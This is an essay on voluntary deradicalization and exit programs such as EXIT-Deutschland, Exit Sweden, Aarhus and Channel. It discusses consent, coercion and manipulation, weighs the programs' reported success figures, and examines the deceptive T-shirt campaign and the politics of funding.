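# Voluntary deradicalization and online redirection: when programs that change people's values are accepted

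## What deradicalization programs try to change, and what makes one voluntary

Deradicalization programs try to draw people away from violent extremism, which means supporting or using violence for an ideological cause. Governments, charities and former extremists run them, both in and outside prisons. The programs offer a range of activities, from job training and therapy to debates about scripture. Maiberg (2026), in *Why do we not have successful deradicalisation programmes?*, describes them as an accepted way of supporting individuals around the world.

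The Forward's *How To Leave the Neo-Nazis in Two Easy Lessons* describes a German named Hartung, who led a neo-Nazi group before he left it. A few months after leaving, he spoke about it on German television. Former comrades then left him dozens of vulgar and threatening voicemails, and two days later he found a link on Facebook to an article calling for his murder. He moved to another city. EXIT-Deutschland, an organization that helps people break with the far right, helped him get police protection, and one of its staff counseled him.

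Few people would object to that, but EXIT aims for more than safety. Its counselors try to help extremists "overcome their worldview", a phrase The Local takes from the organization's website. *Assessing the Effectiveness of Current De-Radicalization Initiatives* (Horgan and Braddock, 2009) notes that officials elsewhere have spoken of programs that "fix minds" or "deprogram terrorists". If a ministry set out to fix the minds of Catholics, gay men, or opposition voters, many people who approve of deradicalization would condemn it, and some would do so even if everyone enrolled had signed a consent form.

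Why are deradicalization programs judged differently from other value-change programs (organized efforts to alter what people believe, want or hold important)? The danger extremists pose explains why somebody should stop them from planting bombs, but it doesn't by itself explain why anybody may try to change what they think.

### Leaving the group and leaving the ideology

Deradicalization means a change in extremist beliefs or values, while disengagement means leaving an extremist group or giving up violence, whether or not beliefs change. The psychologist John Horgan has long argued for this distinction, based on interviews with former members of more than a dozen movements. In *Deradicalization or Disengagement?*, Horgan (2008) reported that almost all of the people he met between 2006 and 2008 had disengaged, but none had deradicalized. Some had left only temporarily and then returned.

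People can also start to lose their convictions before they leave a movement, as a German woman named Privenau did well before she left the far-right scene. In an account that WYSU (2007) published, she described a "double life" in which comrades came over and she made herself join in political conversations that she no longer believed in.

In *Rehabilitating the Terrorists?*, Horgan and Braddock (2010) define disengagement as a change of role, usually to one less involved in violence, which need not include leaving the movement. A gunman who switches to putting up posters for the movement has disengaged by this definition. They say that deradicalization implies cognitive change, but they also apply the word to any initiative that lowers the risk of reoffending by addressing the relevant disengagement issues. By that broader definition, an apprenticeship could count as deradicalization even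 if nobody involved tried to change a belief. The term also implies that being radical is wrong, which is insulting to people who see nothing wrong with it. A radical preacher in northern Lebanon told Horgan that he preferred "reforming".

A program that seeks only disengagement does not claim to change values. It requires of an extremist roughly what the criminal law requires of everyone, so the question of when changing people's values is acceptable mostly does not arise. Silke's *Disengagement or Deradicalization* describes two prison schemes that he considers probably the most successful of the past half century. Under a 1987 law, Italy let imprisoned terrorists work outside prison if they confessed fully, expressed remorse and cut their links with the organization. From 1982, Spain offered early release to prisoners from the Basque separatist group ETA who had not caused death or serious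 injury, provided they renounced violence, promised to respect the law and acknowledged the suffering they had caused. Neither scheme tried to change anyone's opinions, and the people who applied had already decided to leave. Silke adds that during the conflict in Northern Ireland nobody proposed sending moderate Irish Republicans into the prisons to persuade members of the Irish Republican Army (IRA) to adopt a milder Republicanism.

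Researchers disagree about how many programs try to change beliefs. Horgan and Braddock studied schemes in five countries, concluded that such programs rarely aim at deradicalization, and wanted to rename them "risk reduction initiatives". In a later article, *Fully Operational?*, Horgan still called the usual label misleading. Silke disagrees, at least about the prison programs in Saudi Arabia, Indonesia, Yemen and Singapore. He says they start from the premise that the prisoner still believes in the cause, and they try to convince him that he is wrong. Some of this disagreement is about whether to judge a program by its final goal (fewer attacks) or by what happens in the sessions. For the moral question, what happens in the sessions seems the better guide. A cleric who spends six weeks correcting a prisoner's reading of the Qur'an is trying to change the prisoner's beliefs, even if the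 ministry that pays the cleric only wants to prevent attacks.

### Who makes the first move

A program can begin in four ways. An extremist may ask for help, as when a neo-Nazi writes to EXIT-Deutschland and, after some emails and phone calls, agrees to meet. Someone else may make an offer that the person is free to refuse, as when a teacher worries about a pupil and a mentor invites him to talk. An organization may intervene without being asked, for instance by buying an advertisement that appears when somebody searches for extremist videos, and the person who sees it may never learn that a program is behind it. Finally, a state may compel people to attend.

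Many cases fall between clearly voluntary participation, such as a neo-Nazi writing in to a program, and participation under compulsion. Muibu, Vasaturo and colleagues (2025), in *The use of psychological interventions in tertiary prevention programs*, surveyed 34 programs in 22 countries and recorded, where they could, "whether participation was voluntary or not". A yes-or-no answer is reasonable for a survey, but it leaves out the differences among the cases in between.

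A prison might offer to release a man after four of the six years left on his sentence if he completes a course on ideology. If a court imposed that sentence after a fair trial, this is an offer and not a threat, because refusing leaves him where he was before. Still, two years of freedom is a strong inducement, so his agreement differs from an unprompted email to EXIT. If no court had sentenced him and officials alone decided when he went home, the same proposal would be close to a threat, because he might lose a release he was owed anyway by refusing. Saudi Arabia's program looks closer to this second case. Horgan and Braddock report that participants hear at their first meeting that they may join and renounce their movement or face time in prison.

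Fear from outside a program can also push people into it. Hartung had reason to be frightened when EXIT helped him. But EXIT had not made the threats and would not have penalized him for leaving, so it seems wrong to call his participation coerced.

Inducements are common. Horgan and Braddock list amnesty, shorter sentences, better prison conditions, job training and money for the family. Silke suspects that these benefits do more than the religious dialogue to make programs work, and he faulted the British prison program for offering little besides dialogue. He also expects many prisoners to tell the authorities that they have seen their errors if doing so gets them out early. Offering early release makes a prisoner's consent less free and his change of heart harder to believe.

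### Coercion, manipulation and persuasion

A program may use coercion, manipulation or persuasion, and how it begins doesn't determine which it uses later. Coercion secures compliance by force, detention or the threat of a penalty. For example, an officer might tell a detainee to attend classes or lose his family visits. Manipulation deceives people or bypasses their judgment instead of giving them reasons, as when a security agency writes a leaflet against extremism and puts a local youth club's name on it. Persuasion offers reasons or evidence and leaves the decision with the listener. A former fighter might tell a would-be recruit what daily life in the group was like.

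People can be persuaded without an argument. *A former neo-Nazi explains why hate drew him in* (MPR News, 2018) describes a former American neo-Nazi who opened a record store to sell white-power music. He also stocked punk, metal and hip-hop to keep the community's support. The customers who came for those records were often Black, Jewish or gay, and he credits his exit to the compassion he received from people he thought he least deserved it from. He was not in a program. He saw evidence that he had been wrong about these people and drew the conclusion himself.

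One program can involve several kinds of influence. In the Saudi scheme, the threat of prison is coercion, and the long discussions of scripture that follow are at least partly persuasion. The counselors also tell prisoners that they are independent scholars and not officials, although the Interior Ministry coordinates the program. Whether this assurance is manipulative depends on how independent the scholars really are.

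The English philosopher John Stuart Mill proposed a principle in *On Liberty* (1859) that bears on which of these methods a government may use on an adult who hasn't asked for them. Philosophers now call it the harm principle. It permits the use of power over people against their will only to prevent harm to others, not for their own physical or moral good. Mill counts public opinion as a form of power when it coerces, so the principle applies to social pressure as well as to the state. It doesn't restrict argument. If a change would make a man happier or wiser, Mill considers that a good reason to argue or plead with him, but not to compel him.

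Under Mill's harm principle, the state may force a violent extremist to stop planting bombs. It may not force him to stop approving of them on the same grounds, because Mill puts "absolute freedom of opinion and sentiment on all subjects" inside the sphere that society must leave alone. Anyone may still try to persuade him to change his mind, even if he hasn't asked them to. The principle therefore easily permits compulsory disengagement, but compulsory deradicalization is hard to justify under it unless its defenders can show that the belief will lead to harm. Mill doesn't specify, in stating the principle, how likely that harm would have to be.

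Mill also has no separate rule for manipulation, which is neither compulsion nor reasoning. He comes closest when he says that conduct affecting other people stays a private matter only with their "free, voluntary, and undeceived consent", which suggests that he wouldn't give much weight to agreement won by deceit. His principle doesn't cover children, so a program for teenagers needs some other justification. It also excludes "barbarians", for whom he thought despotism legitimate if it aimed at their improvement and achieved it. A government that considers a minority backward could quote that passage to defend forced re-education, which is a good reason to drop that exception and keep the rest of the principle.

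### Why success is hard to measure

If compulsory programs are justified only by the harm they prevent, someone has to show that they prevent it. The usual evidence is the small share of graduates who return to terrorism, but the share is also small among people who never attended a program. Silke puts it at probably under 5 percent of terrorist prisoners. In England and Wales, courts handed down 196 convictions for terrorism-related offenses between September 2001 and March 2008. Nearly 100 of those prisoners were free by early 2009, and the police had re-arrested none of them for terrorism. Silke treats this as what happens without a deradicalization program. The Saudi program's claimed rate of under 3 percent looks ordinary by comparison.

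Later data agree. In Belgium, a review of the files of 557 jihadi convicts found that fewer than 5 percent had re-engaged in terrorism, as the Egmont Institute (2020) reported. By comparison, about 45 percent of all prisoners in England and Wales reoffend within a year, according to the press report in Statewatch's *Convicted terrorists less likely to reoffend than other criminals*. (The comparison flatters the terrorists somewhat, since it sets new terrorist offenses against new offenses of every kind.)

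Researchers need very large studies to tell whether a program reduces a rare outcome. Suppose 4 percent of released prisoners return to terrorism without help, and a program halves this to 2 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference at the conventional 5 percent significance level, a researcher would need about 1,100 people in the program and another 1,100 outside it. Belgium's jihadi convicts from three decades would make up about half of one of these groups.

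The low reoffending figures may be underestimates. *The Threat from Europe's Jihadi Prisoners and Prison Leavers* confirms that few British offenders are convicted of terrorism on separate occasions, but it finds an appreciably higher rate when it includes people whose earlier crimes were related to extremism but were not terrorist offences. HSToday discusses a more worrying possibility, raised by the researcher Hodwitz, that offenders may hide their activities better the second time.

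A program's results can also depend on who enters it. WYSU reported that one German federal program had received 1,000 inquiries in six years, took only 20 percent of them seriously, and offered help to half of those, or about 100 people. These people had come forward on their own and then passed a screening. If nearly all of them stay out of the movement, their own determination could explain it just as well as the counseling.

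A control group would separate the two explanations. Researchers could find more willing people than a program has room for, assign the places by lot and compare the two groups later. Such comparisons are rare. *Psychosocial processes and intervention strategies behind islamist deradicalisation*, a plan for a review of the research, describes existing studies as generally theoretical or descriptive and notes that participants are hard to reach and follow up. Assigning places by lot also raises an ethical problem, because it could mean turning away someone like Hartung while a website was calling for his murder. Simpler checks are often missing too. Maiberg reports that only about half of practitioners assess their clients' progress with standardized tools or criteria fixed in advance.

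Even a perfect reoffending figure would measure only behavior. A program that claims to change beliefs needs evidence about beliefs, and for that, as a witness told Canadian members of Parliament in testimony on openparliament.ca, "We basically have to take people's word for it." Many prisoners in the Saudi program recant after a single session, but the counselors usually give them several more, which suggests they know the problem. The six-week course ends with an exam, which prisoners who want to go home have a strong reason to pass whether or not their beliefs have changed.

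Some of the evidence is encouraging. Muibu and colleagues cite a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of earlier ones) of psychosocial prevention programs in several countries, which found positive effects on behavior and attitudes. Horgan has also become more hopeful. In 2008 his answer to whether programs could undo radicalization in the way some of them assumed was "very simply, no". *Does Deradicalization Work?* (Horgan, Meredith and Papatheodorou, 2020) argued that programs can be effective, though not for everyone, and deserve continued investment. This evidence is probably enough to justify helping someone who has asked for help, but it is a much weaker basis for compelling someone who hasn't, because compulsion has to be justified entirely by the harm it prevents.

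## EXIT-Deutschland and Life After Hate: help for extremists who ask to leave

An exit program helps people leave an extremist movement, usually after they make contact themselves. Norway and Sweden started some of the first in the 1990s to deal with neo-Nazi groups. EXIT-Deutschland, which helped Hartung after his former comrades threatened him, has worked in Germany since 2000. In the United States, Life After Hate does similar work with white supremacists.

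### From Oslo to Berlin

In February 1995, people at a far-right hangout in Oslo shot at anti-racist protesters. The police raided the building and arrested 78 members of extremist groups. *Deradicalization and Disengagement* (Daugherty, 2019) reports that most of them were very young and that their parents hadn't known they were involved. Some of the parents went to a police crime prevention unit, formed support networks, and asked the researcher Tore Bjørgo for advice. Bjørgo believed that people often join such groups for reasons other than ideology, such as wanting friends, and adopt the extremist views after joining. If he was right, it should be possible to get a teenager out by offering him somewhere else to belong, without first changing his mind about race.

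In 1997 the Norwegian government gave this work three years of funding as Project Exit, which trained about 700 teachers, youth workers and police officers. Most of the teenagers hadn't asked for help. The police could summon anyone under 18 whom they believed to be involved in an extremist group, along with the parents, to talk about what the young person wanted from life and how the group would get in the way. Both the teenager and the parents had to attend, but families could choose whether to join the parent networks and the wider program.

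Sweden's movement was much larger than Norway's, with close to 3,000 active members compared with at most 300. Many of them were in their twenties or thirties, an age when parents have little influence. Exit Sweden, which started in 1998 with the help of Kent Lindahl, a former neo-Nazi, therefore waited for people to come forward. Neo-Nazis had attacked defectors, so the founders reasoned that anyone who took the risk of leaving probably meant it.

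The Swedish staff don't argue with clients about ideology, because neo-Nazi groups drill their members in the counterarguments and debate tends to entrench their views. A coach takes the client to ordinary places outside the movement, later discusses what happened there, and is available around the clock in the early days. Deradicalization is still a goal, but the staff expect it to come as the client builds a new life and don't press for it.

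Bernd Wagner, a criminologist and former police detective, and Ingo Hasselbach, a former neo-Nazi leader, founded EXIT-Deutschland in 2000. Like its Swedish counterpart, it waits for people to get in touch, but it treats ideology differently. According to its *Aims*, nobody can leave a radical milieu without critically reassessing the past and dismantling the ideology. EXIT is therefore openly a value-change program, so the question of whether it is acceptable to change people's values applies to it more directly than to the Swedish program.

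### One exit, step by step

Falk Isernhagen told his story in Deutschlandfunk Kultur's 2019 radio report *Droht "Exit" das Aus?*. At his school in Berlin, he felt like an outsider among classmates who spoke Arabic and Turkish. Some older boys took him along to play football, drink beer and listen to music, and he realized only later that they had recruited him deliberately. He became a leading member of a neo-Nazi group. Then somebody published the members' names, photos and addresses online, and attackers, probably from the radical left, put him in hospital. His comrades suggested bringing his girlfriend into the group so they could protect her better. He didn't want to expose someone he loved to that much danger, so he decided he needed a way out and contacted EXIT.

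This fits Bjørgo's theory rather well. Isernhagen joined for the company and left because of his girlfriend, and ideology hardly features in either decision.

Wichmann (2022) explains in *How to use campaigns for exit work?* that EXIT treats getting in touch as a first check of motive. (He works for EXIT, so this is the organization's own account.) Someone who writes in has to admit his doubts to a stranger and trust the stranger not to pass them on. EXIT promises not to give information to the police, the courts or the domestic intelligence service unless the client explicitly allows it.

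Protecting clients from former comrades is an early step. The Berlin police gave Isernhagen bodyguards. EXIT can also help someone move within Germany or abroad, or change his identity. Its counselors can advise clients but can't give them orders. In Sonntagsblatt's *Ich will da weg*, Felix Benneckenstein, a former far-right singer, says he wanted to say goodbye in person to a comrade he still felt close to. His EXIT counselor warned him that this could be dangerous, but he went anyway. He says the meeting removed his last doubts about leaving.

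EXIT puts clients in touch with psychologists and employers, but it gives them no money and doesn't shield them from prosecution, so their requests are easier to believe than those of prisoners who can shorten a sentence by recanting. Still, someone whose comrades want to kill him has a strong reason to say whatever will get him help.

Working through the client's past and ideology takes the longest. Counselors talk with clients about why they joined, why they want to leave and what they are guilty of. Some clients also write about these things, from diary entries to essays, and EXIT publishes some of this writing. An exit takes two to four years on average, and Isernhagen's took two.

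EXIT considers an exit complete when the person has overcome the ideology that guided him and built a lasting new life in line with democratic values. Giving up violence or quitting the group isn't enough. But the standard allows a range of political views and doesn't require support for any particular party. Isernhagen, who now works in emergency medicine, says that he holds some right-wing views and some left-wing ones, and he votes for a satirical party on principle.

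Isernhagen wanted a way out, and his account doesn't mention wanting anyone to change his politics. But EXIT helps only people who are willing to break with their ideology, so a frightened man gets protection and ideological work together. I think he is still mostly free to refuse the ideological work, given how the program works.

EXIT states the condition publicly, so clients can know about it before they start. The police provided the bodyguards, and they presumably owe protection to any threatened citizen, whatever he believes. A client who stops attending the sessions loses EXIT's help but faces no penalty.

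### Former extremists as counselors and speakers

Benneckenstein went on to counsel others and says he has helped about 100 people leave. In BR's *Aussteigerprogramm "Exit" droht das Aus*, he says that without EXIT he might not be alive. Programs hire people like him because someone with doubts may open up to a person who once had the same ones. Daugherty reports that in Sweden this practice also created risks for the coaches. A client's troubles can pull a coach back toward his own old life, and a client sometimes moves through the process faster than the coach did. One remedy is to have other coaches ready to take over.

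EXIT has published standards for formers (its word for former extremists) who speak in public. *The Message* (Krause, Wagner and Wichmann, 2023) requires speakers to have a complete exit by EXIT's own definition, a stable personality, and the ability to draw a message that goes beyond their own story. A counselor goes with them to their first talks and discusses the talks with them afterwards. Pupils should be free not to attend, and the standards recommend asking the parents of minors. EXIT also warns its clients against going public too quickly, and many never go public at all.

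According to the standards, though, a public exit is unavoidable for some clients, depending on their former role. Through the announcement, the old movement learns that the client has left, and the break becomes firmer. Going public presumably also makes it harder for him to change his mind, and it can expose him to threats like those Hartung received. Clients should hear about this before they start.

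Krause and colleagues don't expect one talk to change a radical pupil's mind, but they say something always "sticks". Walsh and Gansewig (2019), in *A former right-wing extremist in school-based prevention work*, tested a similar practice with a randomized trial. The speaker had led a far-right group and then a criminal biker club. He ran his school visits independently of EXIT, and each lasted about three hours. The researchers drew lots to assign 25 ninth-grade classes in northern Germany to a visit and 25 to none. An average of five and a half months later, they compared 300 pupils who had heard him with 264 who hadn't.

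Right after the visit, 90 percent of the pupils gave him one of the top two grades, and 80 percent said they had learned something. But the later survey showed no significant difference in right-wing extremist attitudes between the two groups, and no sign of an effect on delinquency.

The trial has some weaknesses. Walsh and Gansewig also surveyed the classes beforehand but couldn't match pupils' earlier answers to their later ones, so they relied on random assignment to make the groups comparable. The visited classes came from only seven schools, which makes a small effect easy to miss. Pupils needed their parents' consent, which may have kept out some of the far-right teenagers the speaker most wanted to reach. Above all, the trial tested one man addressing whole classes of 15-year-olds, most of whom had no extremism to give up, so it provides little evidence about whether a former neo-Nazi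 can help another who wants to leave. It does show that an audience can find a former extremist authentic and likable without changing its views, so applause and good grades from the audience are poor evidence that these talks work.

### What the success figures can show

Exit programs report very high success rates:

| Program | Result | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|
| Norwegian parent networks, 1995–2000 | 90 of 100 children left neo-Nazi groups | Bjørgo, who helped design the program, cited by Daugherty |
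| Exit Sweden, 1998–2001 | 125 of 133 clients left | A government-ordered evaluation, cited by Daugherty |
| EXIT-Deutschland, to 2019 | 750 successful exits | EXIT, cited by Deutschlandfunk Kultur |
| EXIT-Deutschland, to 2022 | 884 cases, 16 relapses | EXIT, in Wichmann |
| EXIT-Deutschland, to 2026 | Over 1,000 people advised, with few failures | EXIT, cited by Sonntagsblatt |

These people might have left anyway. Of the 133 Swedish clients, 16 had already begun to leave the movement when they first got in touch. Isernhagen had also decided to leave before he contacted EXIT. Norway has no figures on children whose parents stayed out of the networks, so it is unknown how many of the 90 would have left as they grew up. EXIT could have made a rough comparison by following up with the people it turned away in 2019 because of uncertain funding, to see how they fared without the program.

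Some of the successes were also very recent. At least 35 of the 125 Swedes had spent six months or less in the program, and five of them less than a month.

EXIT's totals are hard to reconcile. In 2019 it claimed 750 exits and was looking after 115 current clients. If those were separate people, it had already handled 865 cases, which leaves room for only 19 more by April 2022. But Wichmann says EXIT takes on 20 to 40 a year. Perhaps the 750 included people who were still in counseling. "Exits", "cases" and "people advised" measure different things, so a reader can't combine them to calculate a success rate.

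The 16 relapses come to 1.8 percent of 884 clients. EXIT appears to count only relapses that involved politically motivated crime, so a man who quietly rejoined his old friends might not be counted. With a rate this low, small gaps in follow-up matter a lot. If EXIT had lost touch with a tenth of its clients and half of those had gone back, the true rate would be nearly 7 percent.

A program that depends on grants also has a reason to inflate its numbers. The head of Exit Motala, a separate Swedish program, accused Exit Sweden of doing this deliberately to get more government money. She was in a bitter dispute with Exit Sweden's leaders at the time, so her accusation proves little by itself. But outsiders could not easily check it, because Swedish data protection law makes it hard to follow former clients.

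So the figures can't show that exit programs cause people to leave or keep them from going back. The effect could be large or almost zero. Either way, somebody like Hartung has good reason to want police protection and a new address.

### T-shirts and a charity walk

People can only ask for help if they know it exists, and neo-Nazis mostly hear about EXIT from comrades who call its clients traitors. EXIT therefore also sends counter-narratives (messages meant to undermine extremist ones) to people who haven't asked for help.

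In August 2011, visitors to a far-right rock festival in the town of Gera received free T-shirts with a skull and the words "Hardcore Rebels". The print came off in the wash and revealed a message that the owner could do what his T-shirt had done and that EXIT would help him. EXIT had planned this for a year with an advertising agency. Wichmann describes how the staff invented a biography and emailed the festival's organizer, posing as a supporter who wanted to stay anonymous. When the organizer suggested meeting, they made excuses. They sent 250 shirts, with ordinary ones on top in case somebody tested them. Afterwards they used an old fake profile to watch the reactions in a neo-Nazi forum.

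The second campaign took place in November 2014 in Wunsiedel, a Bavarian town where neo-Nazis march every year because Hitler's deputy Rudolf Hess was once buried there. Donors had promised EXIT €10 for every meter the marchers walked, so unless they stopped, the marchers would raise money to help people leave their own movement. Banners along the route encouraged them, and markings on the road showed how much they had raised.

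Wichmann says that requests for help tripled after the T-shirts, but he gives neither the starting number nor the period. More than 300 German newspapers, blogs and forums covered the stunt, so many of the people who asked for help may never have seen a shirt. After the Wunsiedel march, only 4 of the 250 marchers contacted EXIT and left the movement, and some of them may have been leaving already. One participant later said that raising money for EXIT had weakened his motivation to march.

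EXIT's T-shirts were a deceptive invitation, but the program was still voluntary. EXIT lied to the organizer, and the young men who took a shirt would have refused it if they had known who paid for it. The deception ended when they washed the shirt and a true message appeared with EXIT's name on it, so anyone who then decided to call knew whom he was calling and why. It would be much worse for a counselor to pose as a comrade, befriend a doubter and slowly persuade him, because the doubter would never have had the chance to say no.

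The deception still has drawbacks. EXIT asks frightened people to trust its promise of confidentiality, but it has shown that it can keep up a false identity for months. A neo-Nazi with doubts might reasonably wonder which of his online friends works for EXIT. The forum profile is harder to defend than the shirts, because washing the shirts revealed the deception, and nothing similar would have exposed the profile to the people EXIT was watching.

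The Wunsiedel organizers kept their plan secret beforehand but did not lie to the marchers on the day. The banners accurately described what the march was doing. EXIT chose a funeral march partly because the march's rules forbid participants to react to provocation, so they had to walk past the jokes in silence. Wichmann calls this a "paradox intervention", borrowing the term from psychotherapy. The comparison is a bit too flattering, because patients have usually asked for therapy and the marchers hadn't asked for anything. But public mockery of a public march is an ordinary part of politics and doesn't need the justification that therapy does.

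EXIT defends its campaigns partly as necessary, because the neo-Nazi scene is closed to outsiders, the courts had allowed the marches, and aggressive counter-protests gave the neo-Nazis the confrontation they wanted. Wichmann also argues that criticism should come with an offer of help, delivered with humor. These arguments seem good enough for campaigns that end with a signed message and a phone number, but they wouldn't justify a campaign whose source stayed hidden.

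### Who pays for it

EXIT describes itself as independent of the police, the courts and the intelligence service. This is partly practical, because distrust of every state institution is widespread in the far-right scene. Within a day of the Gera festival, a text message was warning neo-Nazis about EXIT, calling it "the state drop-out program".

EXIT-Deutschland has depended on state money. The German family ministry began funding it in 2013, after a series of murders by the neo-Nazi group NSU, and gave it €225,000 in 2018. The next year, the ministry picked about 100 projects from more than 1,000 applications for its program "Demokratie leben!" ("Live Democracy!"), and EXIT heard nothing. Wagner told taz in *Exitus für Exit?* that he was having to wind up all 115 current cases. The ministry said that demand was high, money was limited and other funding routes were still open. Wagner blamed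 new rules that favored preventing extremism over helping people who were already extremists. Greß reported in *Aussteigerprogramm droht das Aus* that EXIT had already turned some people away.

EXIT survived, and by 2026 it lived almost entirely on donations, according to Wagner. Other German exit projects still rely on "Demokratie leben!", whose budget is shrinking. Deutschlandfunk's *Verband* (2026) put the cut at €20 million, leaving €170 million. New funding rules are due to apply from 2027, but the government hadn't finished adapting them when Sonntagsblatt asked about exit counseling. Uncertain funding is a poor basis for counseling that takes two to four years, but the co-leader of one small project in Hesse could hardly remember a year in which his team knew on January 1 how things would go on.

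The government has also attached new conditions to its funding. Applicants must now expect the domestic intelligence service to vet them, according to *»Demokratie leben«: Verfassungsschutz einbezogen* in junge Welt. The same service watches the people whom exit programs want as clients. Vetting an organization doesn't mean reading its case files, but a neo-Nazi who already suspects a trap may not care about the difference. *Fördertheorie und Förderpraxis* (2026), on the legal blog Verfassungsblog, objects that the ministry increasingly tries to influence the content of the work it funds.

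A funder can also punish criticism, or appear to. Watson's *Deutsche Regierung streicht Gelder für Anti-Extremismusprojekt* (2026) concerns Radikale Töchter, a youth education group rather than an exit program. The interior ministry blocked about €300,000 that officials had already approved, a few weeks after the group accused Chancellor Friedrich Merz of Nazi rhetoric. The ministry gave no reason, and people involved in the process suspected a political motive.

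In the United States, the federal government's choice of which extremists to help has changed with the president. Days before Donald Trump took office in January 2017, the Department of Homeland Security announced grants for 31 groups, including Life After Hate, to which Facebook has since referred users who search for white-supremacist terms. The new administration withdrew the group's $400,000 grant. WBHM's *Trump Administration Cuts Funding to Anti-White-Supremacy Group* reported that the department gave $10 million to 26 other organizations, none of which worked specifically against the so-called alt-right.

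In 2025 the cuts spread to much of the field. ProPublica reported that the department's prevention office, which had awarded nearly $90 million since 2020, lost almost a fifth of its staff in March, and that its director resigned the same night. In July the department canceled $18.5 million in grants and called the programs "ideologically driven" (Mizell, 2025, *DHS cancels $18.5 million in Biden-era grants*). The Advocate reported that one of the canceled grants was $851,836 for an anti-hate conference founded after the 2018 shooting at a Pittsburgh synagogue.

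A government that funds this work can decide which kinds of extremist get help, and can change its mind while clients are still in the process of leaving, though their decision to leave is no less voluntary. Relying on donations avoids that problem but gives programs a reason to seek publicity and report impressive success figures, which are hard to check. It also takes a lot of donations to replace government funding. An online version of the Wunsiedel idea, in which hateful Facebook comments triggered donations, raised a little over €50,000 for EXIT in about six years, less than a quarter of what the ministry had paid in 2018 alone.

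## Aarhus and Channel: mentors offered to people others have reported

EXIT-Deutschland and Exit Sweden mostly wait for extremists to contact them. In the Danish city of Aarhus, and in Channel, the mentoring program for England and Wales, a teacher, parent or police officer reports a person who may not think he needs help. Officials look into his case and, if they are worried, offer him a mentor. He can turn the mentor down, but by then the officials have usually gathered and discussed a good deal of information about him without his agreement.

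### The Aarhus model

East Jutland Police and the city of Aarhus run the Danish program together, as an addition to their ordinary crime prevention work, according to Hedayah's *The Aarhus Model*. In a presentation on their strategy, the police called for "as little expansion as possible" beyond existing methods.

Family members, friends, police officers, social workers and youth club leaders can refer someone to Aarhus's anti-radicalization team, as The Local's *Denmark's 'soft' model for converting jihadists* (2015) reported. The team includes people from several professions who know about radicalization. They assess the risk with a national tool and some local ones, and may then offer counseling, a mentor, and help with education, work or housing. Participants can also join self-help groups to discuss their beliefs, according to The Independent's *Tackling Islamist extremism*.

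Much of the thinking behind the mentoring comes from life psychology, a theory developed by Preben Bertelsen, a psychology professor at Aarhus University. He thinks that everyone has to manage the same basic tasks of living, such as finding a place among other people, and that extremism appeals to people who struggle with them. The European Commission's *Aarhus model* (2024) lists work that Bertelsen wrote with the psychologist Arie Kruglanski on the "significance quest". Kruglanski argues that people need to feel they matter, so a violent cause can attract someone who feels humiliated because it offers him a way to matter.

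If this is right, a mentor who gets a young man back into school may weaken the appeal of extremism without winning an argument about religion. Exit Sweden works on a similar assumption. The theory fits some people better than others, though. A man who has a good job and sincerely believes that God requires him to fight doesn't obviously need help with life skills, and somebody would have to engage with his belief. Bertelsen also takes part in the frontline work, and Omnibus' *What that young man said is worth more than ten published articles* describes him as valuing it for his research. His involvement probably makes his theory more practical, but it also means someone else should test it.

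The program drew most attention for its work with people who had gone to Syria or wanted to go. The Independent reported that Denmark was thought to have produced more Islamist fighters per head since 2012 than any other western European country except Belgium. Denmark helped returnees into education or work only if they had not committed an offense under Danish law. Some who had fought may still have qualified, because it is hard to prove what someone did in a war zone. One objection is that this rewards people for going to Syria, while a law-abiding neighbor without a job gets no mentor. The best reply is that a man who comes back from a war with no work and no friends outside the movement is more dangerous than the neighbor, and that helping him may be cheaper than watching him.

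*The Danish Approach to Countering and Preventing Extremism and Radicalisation* recounts that the mayor of Aarhus presented the city's approach at a White House summit in February 2015. Even a steep fall in departures for Syria wouldn't show that the mentors caused it, though supporters of such a program naturally want to cite one. The most determined people may already have left, and others may have changed their minds after hearing how the war was going. Few people leave any one city for a foreign war, so a single group of friends deciding to stay home could also change the total a lot. A researcher would at least need to know what happened over the same months in similar cities without the program.

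### One pupil's case in Channel

Channel began as a pilot in 2007 and has had a legal basis since 2015. It is part of Prevent, the British government's strategy for stopping people from becoming terrorists or supporting terrorism, under which schools, hospitals and other public bodies must by law watch for people at risk. The Home Office's *Channel duty guidance*, updated in October 2025, describes a 15-year-old pupil who had become fixated on an extreme right-wing group in continental Europe and told people of plans to travel there. Someone with links to the group was encouraging the trip, and the school referred the pupil.

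Every referral goes to the police first. Specialist officers check police databases and decide whether there are reasonable grounds to suspect a risk of radicalization. They close most cases at this point, often after directing the person to another service, and they are likely to keep the case of anyone who seems about to commit a terrorist offense. In the remaining cases, a case officer asks bodies such as the school, the health service and social services what they know, and these bodies have five working days to reply.

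The case officer takes the results to a panel chaired by a senior local government official. The police always attend, and the chair invites other professionals as needed. The person and his family may not attend. The panel has to decide at its first meeting whether to adopt the case, and may not just monitor someone for a while. In the 15-year-old's case, the chair, the police and social services held an emergency meeting because of the travel plans, and the first measure was a restriction on travel. Such a restriction doesn't require consent, so a voluntary program can run alongside compulsory measures.

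After adopting a case, the panel chooses somebody to ask the person for consent to support. If the person hasn't consented within three months, Channel has to close the case. If the person agrees, the panel draws up a plan, which might include therapy, anger management, or help with housing. The panel must always consider ideological support from a mentor, whom the Home Office calls an intervention provider. These mentors are specialists in ideology or theology who need a minister's approval, and their job includes challenging extremist ideas. Channel is therefore a value-change program, at least for the people who get such a mentor.

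The pupil's plan included sessions with an intervention provider, internet training for the parents, careers advice and pastoral support at school. When the outside influence resumed, the mentor returned briefly to check for "disguised compliance", that is, whether the pupil was only pretending to have changed.

The panel reviews open cases every month and closes them when it thinks the risk has fallen far enough. It reviews each closed case again after 6 and 12 months, at a minimum, using new police checks and information from other services. Where appropriate, it also asks the family whether the concerns have returned.

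### How many people say yes

The Home Office's *Individuals referred to and supported through the Prevent Programme* (2025) covers the year to March 2025, in which Prevent received 8,778 referrals. The department counted the outcomes on September 29, 2025.

| Stage or outcome | Number |
|---|---|
| Discussed by a Channel panel | 1,727 |
| Adopted as a case | 1,472 |
| Consented to support | 767 |
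| Did not consent | 616 |
| Consent not recorded | 89 |
| Closed with no further radicalization concerns | 949 |
| Closed because the person withdrew or officials withdrew him | 174 |
| Still open | 349 |

Newer figures, for the year to September 2025, are similar but higher. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, panels discussed 2,159 people and adopted 1,810, and 56 percent consented.

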